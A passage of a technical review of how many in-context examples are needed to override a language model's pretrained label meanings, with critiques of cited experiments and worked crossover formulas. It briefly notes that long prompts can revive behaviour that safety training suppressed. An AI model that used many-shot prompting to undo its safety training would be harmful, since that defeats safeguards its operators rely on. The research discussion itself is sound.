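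The experiment also could not test the claim that the effect is permanent. The researchers argue that more examples were unlikely to close the gap because the curves looked flat near the end, but every test ended at the input limit. Comparing the two LLaMA generations doesn't settle the question either. On film reviews, the 13-billion-parameter model had a gap of 26 points with 66 examples in the first generation and 14 points with 140 in the second. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap grew from 22 points to 34. The generations also differ in their training, so the number of examples is not the only thing that changed.

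In a further experiment, an instruction came before the flipped examples. One version told the model that negative means positive and positive means negative, another told it to ignore all prior knowledge, and a third told it to flip the meaning of all answers. The first and third in particular helped when there were few examples. In long prompts, none of them helped, and performance levelled off below the level reached with ordinary labels, as it had without an instruction.

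The loss of an instruction's head start fits poorly with the simplest Bayesian account, in which the head start should remain however many examples follow. It suggests that the early part of the prompt has less influence as the prompt gets longer.

### A measure that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar makes the stronger claim that prompts with one to eight demonstrations can't change what label words mean to newer models. The experiment tested eight open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight tasks including sentiment, entailment and hate speech. Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight demonstrations, all with ordinary labels or all with flipped ones. The paper reports a "semantic override rate" of zero in every condition.

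The measure is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. If $y^*(x)$ is the true label of an input and $\phi$ is the rule that swaps or rotates labels, it is

$$P\big(f(x) = y^*(x) \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = \phi(y^*(x))\big)$$

But $\phi$ always changes the label, so no single answer can match both. For a positive review, the answer would have to be POS and NEG at once. A model that reversed perfectly would score zero, as would one that ignored the examples or guessed. The measure therefore cannot detect partial or complete change.

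The accuracy figures in the same paper are much more informative. On sentiment there are only two labels, and Krishna Kumar excludes answers that match neither, so every answer that is wrong by the true label follows the flipped one. These are the shares of answers that followed the flipped labels on film reviews:

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
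| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |

The base Llama model passed 50% somewhere between four and eight examples. With eight ordinary labels it got 91.9% right, so it had moved about 65% of the way to a complete reversal, compared with about 11% for Gemma-3-4B. Most of these curves were still climbing steeply at eight examples, so a test that stops there is weak evidence that a model can't reverse. The instruction at the top of each prompt also supports the ordinary meanings.

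Results from tasks with more than two labels are stronger evidence for Krishna Kumar's view that the models failed to learn a coherent new mapping. In these tasks, a model can leave its default without adopting the new rule, because some answers fit neither. Given eight news-topic examples with rotated labels, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the true label 43.9% of the time, the rotated label 20.8%, and one of the other two labels 35.3%. If its wrong answers had been spread evenly, each of the three wrong labels would have received 18.7%, so the rotated label had only a slight advantage.

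On SNLI, an entailment dataset, the model's wrong answers also split almost evenly between the rotated label (23.8%) and the other wrong label (22.3%). Some of these errors would have occurred with ordinary labels too, but the examples seem to have weakened the model's default much more than they taught it the rotation.

### Copying labels without accepting new meanings

Eight demonstrations can stop a model from giving the right answer almost entirely, even though eight can't reliably change what a label means. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat". The test inputs described the other animal, for example with "barks, fetches sticks". Accuracy was 0% to 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt contained both labels equally often.

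The same happened with "positive" and "negative", "hot" and "cold", and "big" and "small" in the three models that Liu tested on all four tasks. It also happened in a version with four animals, where all three models scored 0% when the demonstrations shared one wrong label.

When every demonstration has the label "cat", a model can give that answer by copying, without learning anything new about cats or dogs. To answer from demonstrations, a model has to work out which words are possible answers and which of them goes with the new input. Here the demonstrations leave only one possible answer, so the model doesn't have to choose.

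Suppose a prompt flips the labels on sixteen reviews, so that eight praising ones are labelled "negative" and eight critical ones "positive". Both words appear equally often, so copying label words only narrows the answer to the two words the model would have used anyway. To choose between them, the model can follow the pairings in the prompt or the words' ordinary meanings, which conflict. A model that copies label words very reliably may still choose by ordinary meaning.

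Invented labels show the first step most clearly. When Liu drew the labels from five short words such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", four models gave those words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this contradicts Xie and colleagues' Bayesian theory, because a random mixture of invented words matches no concept from pretraining and should therefore count as uninformative. That may not follow, because "Answer with one of these words" is a simple rule that fits such a prompt well, and a Bayesian learner that considered it would also give "dog" very little probability.

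Some evidence suggests that models work out the right answer and then discard it. Liu decoded the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B as if each were the last. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" scored higher than "cat" almost every time, whether the demonstrations had one label or both. By layer 14, accuracy with single-label prompts had dropped to 0%. But the reported score covers only inputs for which "dog" was correct, so a decoding method that favoured "dog" regardless of the input would also score highly at layers 9 to 11. Accuracy with balanced labels also fell, to 49%, so much of the apparent knowledge was lost in later layers even without misleading labels.

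Liu got a stronger result by replacing the output of the attention components in three layers of Pythia-1B with their output from a matching prompt that had balanced labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, almost the same as the 44.3% in the balanced prompt. Attention in those layers therefore carries most of the effect of the repeated label.

Models do not always copy a label that conflicts with its ordinary meaning, even when the prompt contains the answer. In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues included the test review itself among ten demonstrations, so the model could answer correctly by copying that review's label. This raised accuracy on flipped labels, but not to 100%, and accuracy remained highest with ordinary labels.

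### Teaching the same reversal by changing the weights

Fine-tuning is one way to check whether the examples contain enough information. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) used a puzzle that lists movements and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. In the flipped version, the model has to answer "no" when they do and "yes" when they don't. The paper compared three ways of giving the examples to Gemma-2 27B: in a prompt, through fine-tuning, and through fine-tuning on sequences that contained demonstrations.

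Prompting alone did very poorly on the flipped labels. Both kinds of fine-tuning did significantly better, especially the combined method. With fewer than ten examples, though, the advantage of ordinary fine-tuning was misleading. The fine-tuned model was close to guessing, which gets about half the flipped answers right. The prompted model scored lower because it solved the puzzle and gave the ordinary answer, which counted as wrong.

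The flipped examples therefore contain enough information to teach the reversal, but prompting uses it less effectively than training does. The comparison is not quite equal, because the researchers chose between one and fifteen training steps for each new example, whereas a prompted model reads each demonstration once. The result could mean that there is a limit to how far prompting can reverse the preference, or that prompting gets less evidence from each example and would need many more.

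Prompting can stop improving as more examples become available even when the labels keep their usual meanings, which suggests that at least part of the problem is unrelated to reversing a default. Across 23 reasoning tasks, Bornschein and colleagues found that a model scored 64.6% by prompting when 30 examples were available and 64.2% when about 150 were. With fine-tuning, the same model's score rose from 62.6% to 72.6% over the same increase in examples.

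Demonstrations can counter some preferences stored in a model's weights. Schoch and Ji used them to counter a length bias that fine-tuning had introduced. This is easier than getting a model to follow flipped labels. A model that stops judging reviews by length can return to a way of reading them that its pretraining already supports, while a model that calls praise "negative" has to go against its pretraining. The model also only has to lose its preference about length, rather than acquire the opposite one.

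### A strong prior or a limit on prompting?

One explanation for these failures is that a few dozen examples are too little evidence to overcome a strong default. The steep curves in Krishna Kumar's data and the near-complete reversal of LLaMA-2-70B on film reviews both fit this explanation. The results on private messages also fit, because flipping the labels barely hurt performance where the models had little prior preference.

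The other explanation is that prompting can change a model's preferences only up to a limit. Kossen and colleagues' curves support this because they flatten at the end, as does the finding that instructions stop helping in long prompts. If each example added a fixed amount to the log-odds, the probabilities under flipped and ordinary labels should converge as the prompt grows.

A limit of this kind need not involve anything special about the meanings of words. It could follow from the tendency, which the same researchers found, to give more weight to examples near the end of the prompt. Suppose each example counts for a fraction $\lambda$ of the one after it. However many examples the prompt contains, their total weight then stays below

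$$w + \lambda w + \lambda^2 w + \cdots = \frac{w}{1-\lambda}$$

With the illustrative 10% discount from earlier, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the total can never reach $10w$, which is 4.05 for the 3-to-2 learner. A default of 99 to 1 has log-odds of 4.6, so this learner would never switch. Without the discount, it would switch after twelve examples. With it, the learner would give the new rule a probability of about 33% after 30 examples, and that probability would level off below 37%.

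This version also fits the weaker failures. If the default were 9 to 1, the learner would switch but would always be less confident than with ordinary labels, much like LLaMA-2-70B. If the discount also applied to instructions, an instruction at the start of the prompt would lose its influence as examples accumulated after it. Liu reports an extreme case of the same tendency, in which one correctly labelled demonstration just before the test input raised accuracy from 0% to 100% despite seven misleading ones, but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

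The discounting explanation is only a hypothesis, because none of these experiments estimated $\lambda$, and in Qiu and colleagues' tests the most influential position was not always the last. A prompt several times longer could help distinguish it from the explanation that the default is merely strong. The extra examples should reverse the default if it is merely strong, but change almost nothing if the evidence levels off.

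## Do hundreds of examples succeed where dozens fail?

If a model keeps adding up the evidence in a long prompt, three hundred examples could override a preference that thirty cannot. The best-known support for this idea is a 2024 study of many-shot prompting by Agarwal and colleagues. *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) credits the study with showing that many examples can mitigate biases from pretraining.

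One of their tasks was to label the sentiment of financial text with the labels' meanings swapped. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used the same task in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They also tested models on personality questionnaires, where the switch came early enough to show the whole dose-response curve.

### Questionnaires with up to 128 examples

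The five questionnaires were each for a persona that models rarely adopt by default, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of them and "no" to the other half, so a model that always gave the same answer would match the persona only half the time. Every example in a prompt gave the persona's answer.

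Bigelow and colleagues ran the questionnaires on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sets of examples at each length. As examples accumulated, this probability rose slowly at first, then quickly around 50%, and levelled off near its maximum. Llama-3.1-8B needed more examples to match the narcissist than to match the other four personas. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples.

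Dozens of examples were enough for these preferences, but the researchers chose the questionnaires partly because models learned them quickly enough for the whole curve to fit within 128 examples. The experiment is good evidence about the shape of the curve when examples override a default, but it doesn't show how often they do so within 128 examples.

The financial task was harder. The researchers rotated its three labels, so that each kind of sentiment took another's label. The model needed substantially more examples to adopt the rotated labels than to adopt a persona. Of these results, this one comes closest to the claim that hundreds of examples succeed where dozens fail. Long prompts can also revive behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

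### The crossover formula

Bigelow and colleagues start from the same log-odds sum as before, with a prior and a fixed amount of evidence from each example. They then reduce the evidence to fit an earlier finding, that a model's loss on each new example falls as a power of the number of examples. If the excess loss on the $n$th example is $A/n^{\alpha}$, the total over $N$ examples is about

$$\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

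An ideal learner's evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. Dividing the total by $N$ gives a discount of $\gamma N^{-\alpha}$, where $\gamma = A/(1-\alpha)$, and the researchers apply this discount to every example in the prompt. The log-odds of the new rule are then

$$L(N) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the prior log-odds, which is negative when the model favours its default. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly additional examples lose value. With $\alpha = 0$, this is the earlier formula, in which every example counts equally. The probability of the new rule is $1/(1+e^{-L})$, which gives an S-shaped curve. Setting $L$ to zero gives the crossover point:

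$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Take a learner that starts at 99 to 1 against the new rule, so that $b = -4.6$, and suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. These values are only illustrative. The crossover comes at about 21 examples, and the probability of the new rule rises as follows:

| Examples | Probability of the new rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 6.9% |
| 16 | 35.4% |
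| 32 | 74.2% |
| 64 | 96.8% |
| 128 | 99.9% |

The first example adds 1 to the log-odds and the hundredth adds only 0.05, but the total has no upper limit as long as $\alpha$ is below 1. Under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, enough examples will therefore overcome any default. With the recency discount in the previous section, each example counted for a fixed fraction of the next one, so the total evidence could not exceed a fixed limit.

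"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. With the same prior and the same $\gamma$, the crossover depends on $\alpha$ like this:

| $\alpha$ | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 448 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 million |

A learner with $\alpha = 0.75$ would keep its default through a few dozen examples and lose it after several hundred, as the claim about long prompts predicts. A learner with $\alpha = 0.9$ would in practice never switch, and its curve over the testable range might look much like that of a learner with a true ceiling. The flattening that Kossen and colleagues saw near the input limit could therefore come from a learner that switches very slowly or from one with a true ceiling.

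The strength of the default also matters more than in the simple formula. With $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling the starting log-odds from −4.6 to −9.2 quadruples the crossover, from about 21 examples to about 85.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues also shifted the prior directly. They took a vector that points from the model's ordinary answers towards the persona's and added it to the model's internal activations. In the formula, this adds the same amount to $b$ regardless of the examples, so the crossover comes earlier or later.

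For each model and questionnaire, they fitted four numbers to 725 averages, one for every combination of 29 steering strengths (multiples of the added vector) and 25 prompt lengths. They repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. The correlations between these predictions and the models' actual behaviour were very high:

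| Model | Probability of the persona's answer | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for behaviour was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.96 for the rotated financial labels. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that a model already tends to show, such as openness. For some of those traits, the probability rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than the formula predicts.

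These figures support the formula's general shape, but they don't test it at new prompt lengths. The held-out data came from new steering strengths, and the fit had already used every prompt length. A correlation also doesn't measure some kinds of error. For example, it would still be perfect if every predicted crossover were 30% too high.

Another limit is that Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 sets of examples, because they wanted to describe typical behaviour. A smooth average could hide sets that each switch abruptly at a different point, so the formula may poorly predict the model's behaviour on any single prompt.

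The formula also assumes two competing rules, which fits the financial task poorly because that task has three labels. The rotated label can be the most probable at 40%, but its log-odds don't reach zero until 50%. All of the models except the 70-billion-parameter Llama were small.

### If only some of the examples disambiguate

Every label in these experiments supported the new rule, so the following extension to mixed prompts is an untested inference. In Bigelow and colleagues' likelihood, a rule loses support for each label that it fails to predict. An ambiguous example fits both rules and costs neither of them anything. But the discount $N^{-\alpha}$ depends on the length of the whole prompt, so ambiguous examples would still weaken the others. If a share $q$ of the examples disambiguate, the log-odds and the crossover become

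$$L(N) = b + \gamma\, q\, N^{1-\alpha} \qquad\qquad N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma q}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

There is a second way to extend the formula. The discount might depend only on the number of disambiguating examples, perhaps because a model learns less from each repetition of the same lesson. The two versions agree when every example disambiguates, and diverge quickly when some don't. These are the total numbers of examples needed with the same values as before ($b = -4.6$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$):

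| Share that disambiguate | Discount depends on the whole prompt | Discount depends on disambiguating examples only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 21 |
| Half | 85 | 42 |
| A quarter | 339 | 85 |

In the second version, the learner always needs about 21 disambiguating examples. In the first, it needs about 42 when they make up half of the prompt and about 85 when they make up a quarter. A user who wrote mostly ambiguous examples would then need hundreds in total to reverse a default, while about 21 would be enough if all of them were disambiguating.

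The first version also predicts that adding ambiguous examples can reverse a switch to the new rule. With 30 disambiguating examples alone, the new rule has a probability of 71%. Adding 90 ambiguous examples cuts this to 13%, although none of them favors the default over the new rule. Neither of the ideal learners described earlier would switch back because of them.

The small Transformers trained on modular arithmetic provide a rough check. When an average of four in sixteen examples were identifying, their error was between their errors with only two identifying examples and with only four. The first version, with $\alpha = 0.5$, would count those four as only one, so the result is closer to the second version. But those models had no default to overcome, and a large pretrained model might weigh its examples differently.

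The same formula covers examples that contradict the new rule. If a share $s$ of the labels follow the default and the rest follow the new rule, the factor $q$ becomes $1-2s$. A prompt with a quarter of its examples contradicting the new rule would then need about 85 examples, the same as a prompt with half of its examples ambiguous.

### The same model with a zero override rate

Krishna Kumar reported that eight small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, never overrode the meanings of their labels. Bigelow and colleagues found that models of about the same size could adopt rotated labels, and their main analyses used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Three differences between the experiments explain most of the apparent conflict.

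One difference is that Krishna Kumar's override rate can only be zero, as explained earlier, whereas Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of the flipped label, which can range from 0 to 100%.

The number of examples may also matter. Krishna Kumar tested at most eight, and the model's behavior was still changing at that point. On sentiment tasks, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points with one flipped example and by more than 40 points with eight. With eight, about half of the model's answers followed the flipped labels. This looks more like the lower half of an S-shaped curve than a fixed limit on how often the model can follow flipped labels.

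The third is the kind of flip. With three or more labels, a model also has to learn which label replaces which, and eight examples include each of three pairings only two or three times. With eight examples, the same Llama model gave the rotated label for 27.0% of test inputs on MultiNLI, below the rate for random guessing. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' report that a model needs substantially more examples to follow rotated labels than to adopt a persona.

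The two experiments used different datasets, and Krishna Kumar's prompts began with an instruction to classify the text in the ordinary way, so some of the remaining difference may come from the tasks.

Even smaller models respond somewhat to flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested several architectures, including Mamba and Zamba models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, and scored them against flipped labels. Every model improved with examples on reading comprehension tasks, and those that rely on attention improved most. These gains don't necessarily mean the models reversed their answers, because a model that starts by giving the ordinary answers scores very low against flipped labels and can gain a lot just by becoming less certain.

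The first few flipped examples can even raise accuracy, as they did in one of Krishna Kumar's tasks. Llama-3.1-8B had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. It was right 40.6% of the time without examples, 71.6% with eight flipped examples, and 78.4% with ordinary labels. The examples probably helped the model recognize the task, and this outweighed the effect of the flipped labels. The log-odds formula leaves out this benefit, so it may describe very short prompts poorly.

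### Replacing the rules of arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test of an even stronger default, because models are trained on enormous amounts of text that follow its ordinary rules. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) took calculations from school maths problems and changed the rules in nine ways. In one version "+" meant multiplication, in another every result was negated, and in a third two digits were swapped. The models had to work out the new rule from up to 512 solved examples.

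Without examples, most models scored about 20%, because the ordinary answer is also right under the new rules about that often. If the examples resembled the test questions, roughly a fifth of them were therefore ambiguous. The table gives average accuracy over the nine rules. Its last column is for prompts that stated the rule in words and gave no examples.

| Model | 0 examples | 8 | 64 | 512 | Rule stated, no examples |
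|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.7% | 42.3% | 51.2% | 57.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% | 63.5% |

Hundreds of examples did help, but most of the gain came from the first eight. GPT-5 made 79% of its total gain by then, and Qwen2.5-72B made 67%. Going from 64 to 512 examples added 1 to 6 points for the models in the table. None of them switched only after hundreds of examples, although an average over nine rules could hide a late switch on one of them.

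O'Brien and colleagues distinguished between reversions, where the model gives the ordinary answer, and what they call novel errors, where its answer is wrong under both the old rule and the new one. As the number of examples rose, Qwen2.5-72B's reversions became rarer on most rules and its novel errors became more common. The examples had weakened the default, and the remaining errors came mostly from difficulty working out or applying the new rule.

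That wasn't true of every rule. Qwen2.5-72B still often reverted after 512 examples when the rule swapped two digits or reversed the order of the digits. For Qwen2.5-7B, reversions fell at first, then rose again in longer prompts. A formula in which evidence only accumulates can't produce that later rise, but one in which long prompts weaken the evidence could.

The final column suggests that finding the rule was harder than applying it. Stating the rule in a sentence worked better than 512 examples for every model in the table except GPT-5, which scored 96.4% when it had both. The prompt also told the models that mathematical notation had changed, which must have weakened the default before they read any examples. A model without that warning might need more examples.

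### Images that contradict expectations

Models that read images face a similar conflict when a picture shows something atypical. A model shown an edited picture of a three-legged peacock may answer that the bird has two legs, as peacocks normally do. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples could correct such errors on five tasks, including counting legs and naming the shape of a road sign.

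The prompts held up to 32 examples, with typical and edited pictures in roughly equal numbers where possible. Typical pictures are ambiguous examples, because looking at the image and recalling what is normal give the same answer, while edited pictures are disambiguating ones. With 16 examples, about half of them disambiguating, accuracy on edited pictures rose by 27.2 points for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 15.1 points for the 32-billion version. Accuracy on typical pictures changed by less than 3 points.

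Dozens of examples were enough to weaken this default considerably, even in half-ambiguous prompts, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less. When asked which way an object faced, the 8-billion version did worse on edited pictures with 16 examples than with none.

Wang and colleagues also asked models to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, where no expectation about animals could mislead them. Examples improved some counts and worsened others, so the default wasn't the only obstacle. A few dozen examples don't seem to make an unreliable skill reliable. A model that fails to follow a new rule may therefore be unable to apply it, and hundreds more examples might not change that.

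Examples raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy at counting legs by 32.6 points on edited animals but lowered it by 7.0 points on typical ones. They weakened the model's default of recalling the usual number, which usually gives the right answer for typical animals.

### What the extra examples add

Much of the evidence for very long prompts comes from tasks where the model has no default behaviour for the examples to reverse. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested models of about 7 billion parameters with up to 2,000 examples and found that accuracy often kept rising as examples were added. For a version of Llama-2 adapted to long inputs, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five classification tasks.

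Four of those tasks had between 50 and 151 labels. Ten examples can show at most ten labels, so hundreds help just by showing the model the possible answers. This benefit is separate from overcoming a preference, and it is small when a task has only two labels. Bertsch and colleagues also tested two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, with 50 to 3,000 examples of the 151-label task. The models' accuracy levelled off fairly early, and at least part of the improvement came from giving fewer invalid labels.

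The researchers argue that long prompts help mainly because a model can find examples similar to the new input. Their evidence is that accuracy hardly fell when the model processed each example using only nearby examples, but processed the test input using all of them. If the explanation is right, a model could also get better at following flipped labels without learning a reversed rule. With a thousand flipped reviews in the prompt, one is likely to resemble the new review closely, and the model can copy its label. Distinguishing copying from learning the rule would require a test on unusual inputs.

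The order of the examples also mattered less in long prompts. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling ten. But grouping examples with the same label lowered accuracy much more in long prompts than in short ones. With 1,169 examples, grouping lowered one Llama-2 model's accuracy on the 151-label task by 25.7 points. An experimenter who put all the disambiguating examples together in a long prompt might therefore underestimate how well they work.

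Working out a hidden rule is a better test of whether models combine evidence, because copying a similar example isn't enough. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models between 4 and 2,048 input-output pairs from simple computer programs and asked for the output on a new input. Most models' accuracy stopped rising at 256 examples or fewer, although the prompts fitted within their input limits.

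To find out why, Yan and colleagues lengthened 16-example prompts by repeating their examples. Repeats add no new information, so if fresh examples help more than repeats, the model is using the extra evidence. Fresh examples did help more for most of the five models tested, but their advantage shrank beyond 512 examples. The researchers conclude that too much information distracts a model. In the crossover formula, their result would mean that evidence accumulates even more slowly in very long prompts than in moderately long ones.

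In *MIR-Bench*, accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than an eighth of the example outputs were wrong, and models kept a fair part of it even when three quarters were wrong. Jiao and colleagues found much larger losses from a single conflicting example in prompts of up to eight. One possible reason is that their conflicting examples followed a rival rule that the models could adopt, while the wrong outputs in *MIR-Bench* may have had no rule in common.

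### When more examples do harm

In several experiments, accuracy eventually fell as the number of examples rose:

- *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested improved at first, reached a peak and then declined. Accuracy fell sharply beyond 900 examples, even in the larger models.
- In *MatheMagic*, Llama3-8B reached 32.7% with 64 examples and dropped sharply after 128.
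- *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B was the best of its models on MultiNLI with 4 examples and the worst with 128. The other models didn't show this pattern.
- In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), a model did worse on some tasks with hundreds of examples than with a few, and more often gave its answer in the wrong format.

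The length of the prompt can cause such a decline on its own. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes an experiment that kept lengthening a prompt with demonstrations in two ways. Both helped at first, but accuracy eventually fell below its level with no demonstrations. By contrast, Bertsch and colleagues saw no significant decline on their classification tasks.

The kind of task may account for part of this disagreement. *AdapShot* (2026) summarizes work by Zou and colleagues (2025) that separates tasks in which a model needs only the most similar examples from tasks in which it has to use all of them. Models handled prompts of 64,000 tokens on the first kind, but some got worse at 16,000 tokens on the second. Looking up a similar customer query requires only the most similar examples. Inferring that labels follow punctuation instead of sentiment seems closer to the kind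 that requires all of them, so performance may start to decline with shorter prompts when a user is trying to change which feature a model follows.

A model that still follows its default after 500 examples could have a very strong default, or it could be losing track of the examples. Comparing flipped labels with ordinary ones in prompts of the same length helps to separate these explanations, because the model can follow ordinary labels without overriding its default. The newest leading commercial model in any of these experiments is GPT-5, from 2025. A search found no such comparison using hundreds of examples on the leading commercial models of 2026.

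## Can results from short prompts predict results from long ones?

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formula that could predict results from long prompts based on results from short ones. Such a forecast would be valuable if, for example, a model still followed its default after eight examples of a new rule, because writing a hundred more takes time and may change nothing.

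### The Bayesian scaling law

The formula describes a learner that is unsure which of several tasks it faces. Before reading any examples, it gives each task $m$ a prior probability $\rho_m$. Each task gives an example of the kind in the prompt a probability $P_m$. After $n$ identical examples, Bayes' rule makes the weight of each task proportional to $\rho_m P_m^n$. The learner averages the tasks' probabilities by these weights, so its probability for the next example is

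$$p(n) = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}$$

Real examples contain many tokens, and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply $n$ by an efficiency coefficient $K$, which they estimate from the data. If $K$ is 0.05, twenty examples count as one full update. With only two tasks, a new rule (+) and a default (−), the law is

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_-P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn} + \rho_-P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

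Each example adds $K\log(P_+/P_-)$ to the log-odds of the new rule, so the log-odds rise in a straight line, as they do for the ideal learner. The probability of the answer rises slowly at first and then faster. Suppose the new rule has a prior of 1% and gives the labels in the prompt a probability of 90%, the default gives them 10%, and $K$ is 0.05. The learner then gives the new rule's label a probability of 10.8% with no examples, 11.9% with eight, and 30.3% with 32. The probability passes 50% at 42 examples and reaches 83.6% at 64.

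Someone who stopped at eight examples would have seen a rise of about one percentage point. Recording only the most probable label would have shown no change through the first 41 examples.

### Four formulas for the same curve

Arora and colleagues compared their law with three formulas that don't assume Bayesian learning. These describe the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer:

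| Formula | Loss after $n$ examples |
|---|---|
| Power | $C n^{-\alpha} + E$ |
| Bounded power | $C(1+n/n_c)^{-\alpha} + E$ |
| Logistic | $C/(1+(n/n_c)^{\alpha}) + E$ |

In each formula, $E$ is the loss that remains no matter how many examples the prompt contains, $C$ scales the part of the loss that examples can remove, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly they remove it. The constant $n_c$ sets the prompt length at which the curve bends.

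In both power laws, each additional example lowers the loss by less than the one before, so neither can stay nearly flat for thirty examples and then drop. The Bayesian law can, and so can the logistic formula if $\alpha$ is above 1. The choice of formula could therefore matter a lot to someone trying to override a default.

The researchers tested the formulas on small models with up to 16 layers, which they trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial language. Five hidden processes generate its text, and all the examples in a prompt came from one of them. The researchers fitted each formula to the first part of every curve and measured its error on the rest. They divided the root-mean-square error by the average probability, so 0.05 means an error of about 5% of that average. The table shows averages for models with at least three layers, because shallower ones did not learn from the examples.

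| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Bounded power | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.0493 | 0.0621 | 0.1138 | 0.0814 |
| First 10% | 0.0439 | 0.0415 | 0.0572 | 0.0611 |
| First 20% | 0.0347 | 0.0342 | 0.0356 | 0.0354 |
| First 50% | 0.0295 | 0.0288 | 0.0287 | 0.0286 |
| All of it (no forecast) | 0.0279 | 0.0274 | 0.0272 | 0.0268 |

All four formulas fit the complete curves about equally well. The Bayesian law was clearly better only when forecasting from the first 5% of the curve, where it had the lowest error at every model depth. With the first 10%, the power law was slightly better on average. If the prompts filled the models' 1,024-token window, the first 5% held about five of the longest examples or thirteen of the shortest, which is about as many as a user might try first.

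The Bayesian law's good forecasts also depended on a simplification. With five tasks, the full version has 31 numbers to estimate, because each task can give a different probability to examples from each of the others. The version in the table assumes that a task gives the same probability to examples from any other task, which leaves 16 numbers. The full version fit the complete curves slightly better, with an error of 0.0269, but its forecasts from the first 5% had an error of 0.1820, the worst of all. Both versions use Bayes' rule, so the rule alone can't explain the good forecasts.

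A more serious limitation for the practical question is that the five processes were equally common in training, so the models had no strong default for the examples to overturn. The test shows that the law can predict how a model settles on a task from a neutral start, but it didn't test whether the law can predict when examples will override a model's strong preference.

### Why a good fit doesn't make a model Bayesian

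If three formulas with no Bayesian assumptions fit the data equally well, the fit can't show that the models use Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the behaviour of real models is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation.

A better test checks for a property that every Bayesian learner must have. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for the martingale property, which applies when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model makes a prediction, generates some further examples itself, adds them to its prompt and predicts again. The new prediction may be higher or lower, but a Bayesian learner's average prediction over many such continuations must equal the original one, because its own guesses contain no new information.

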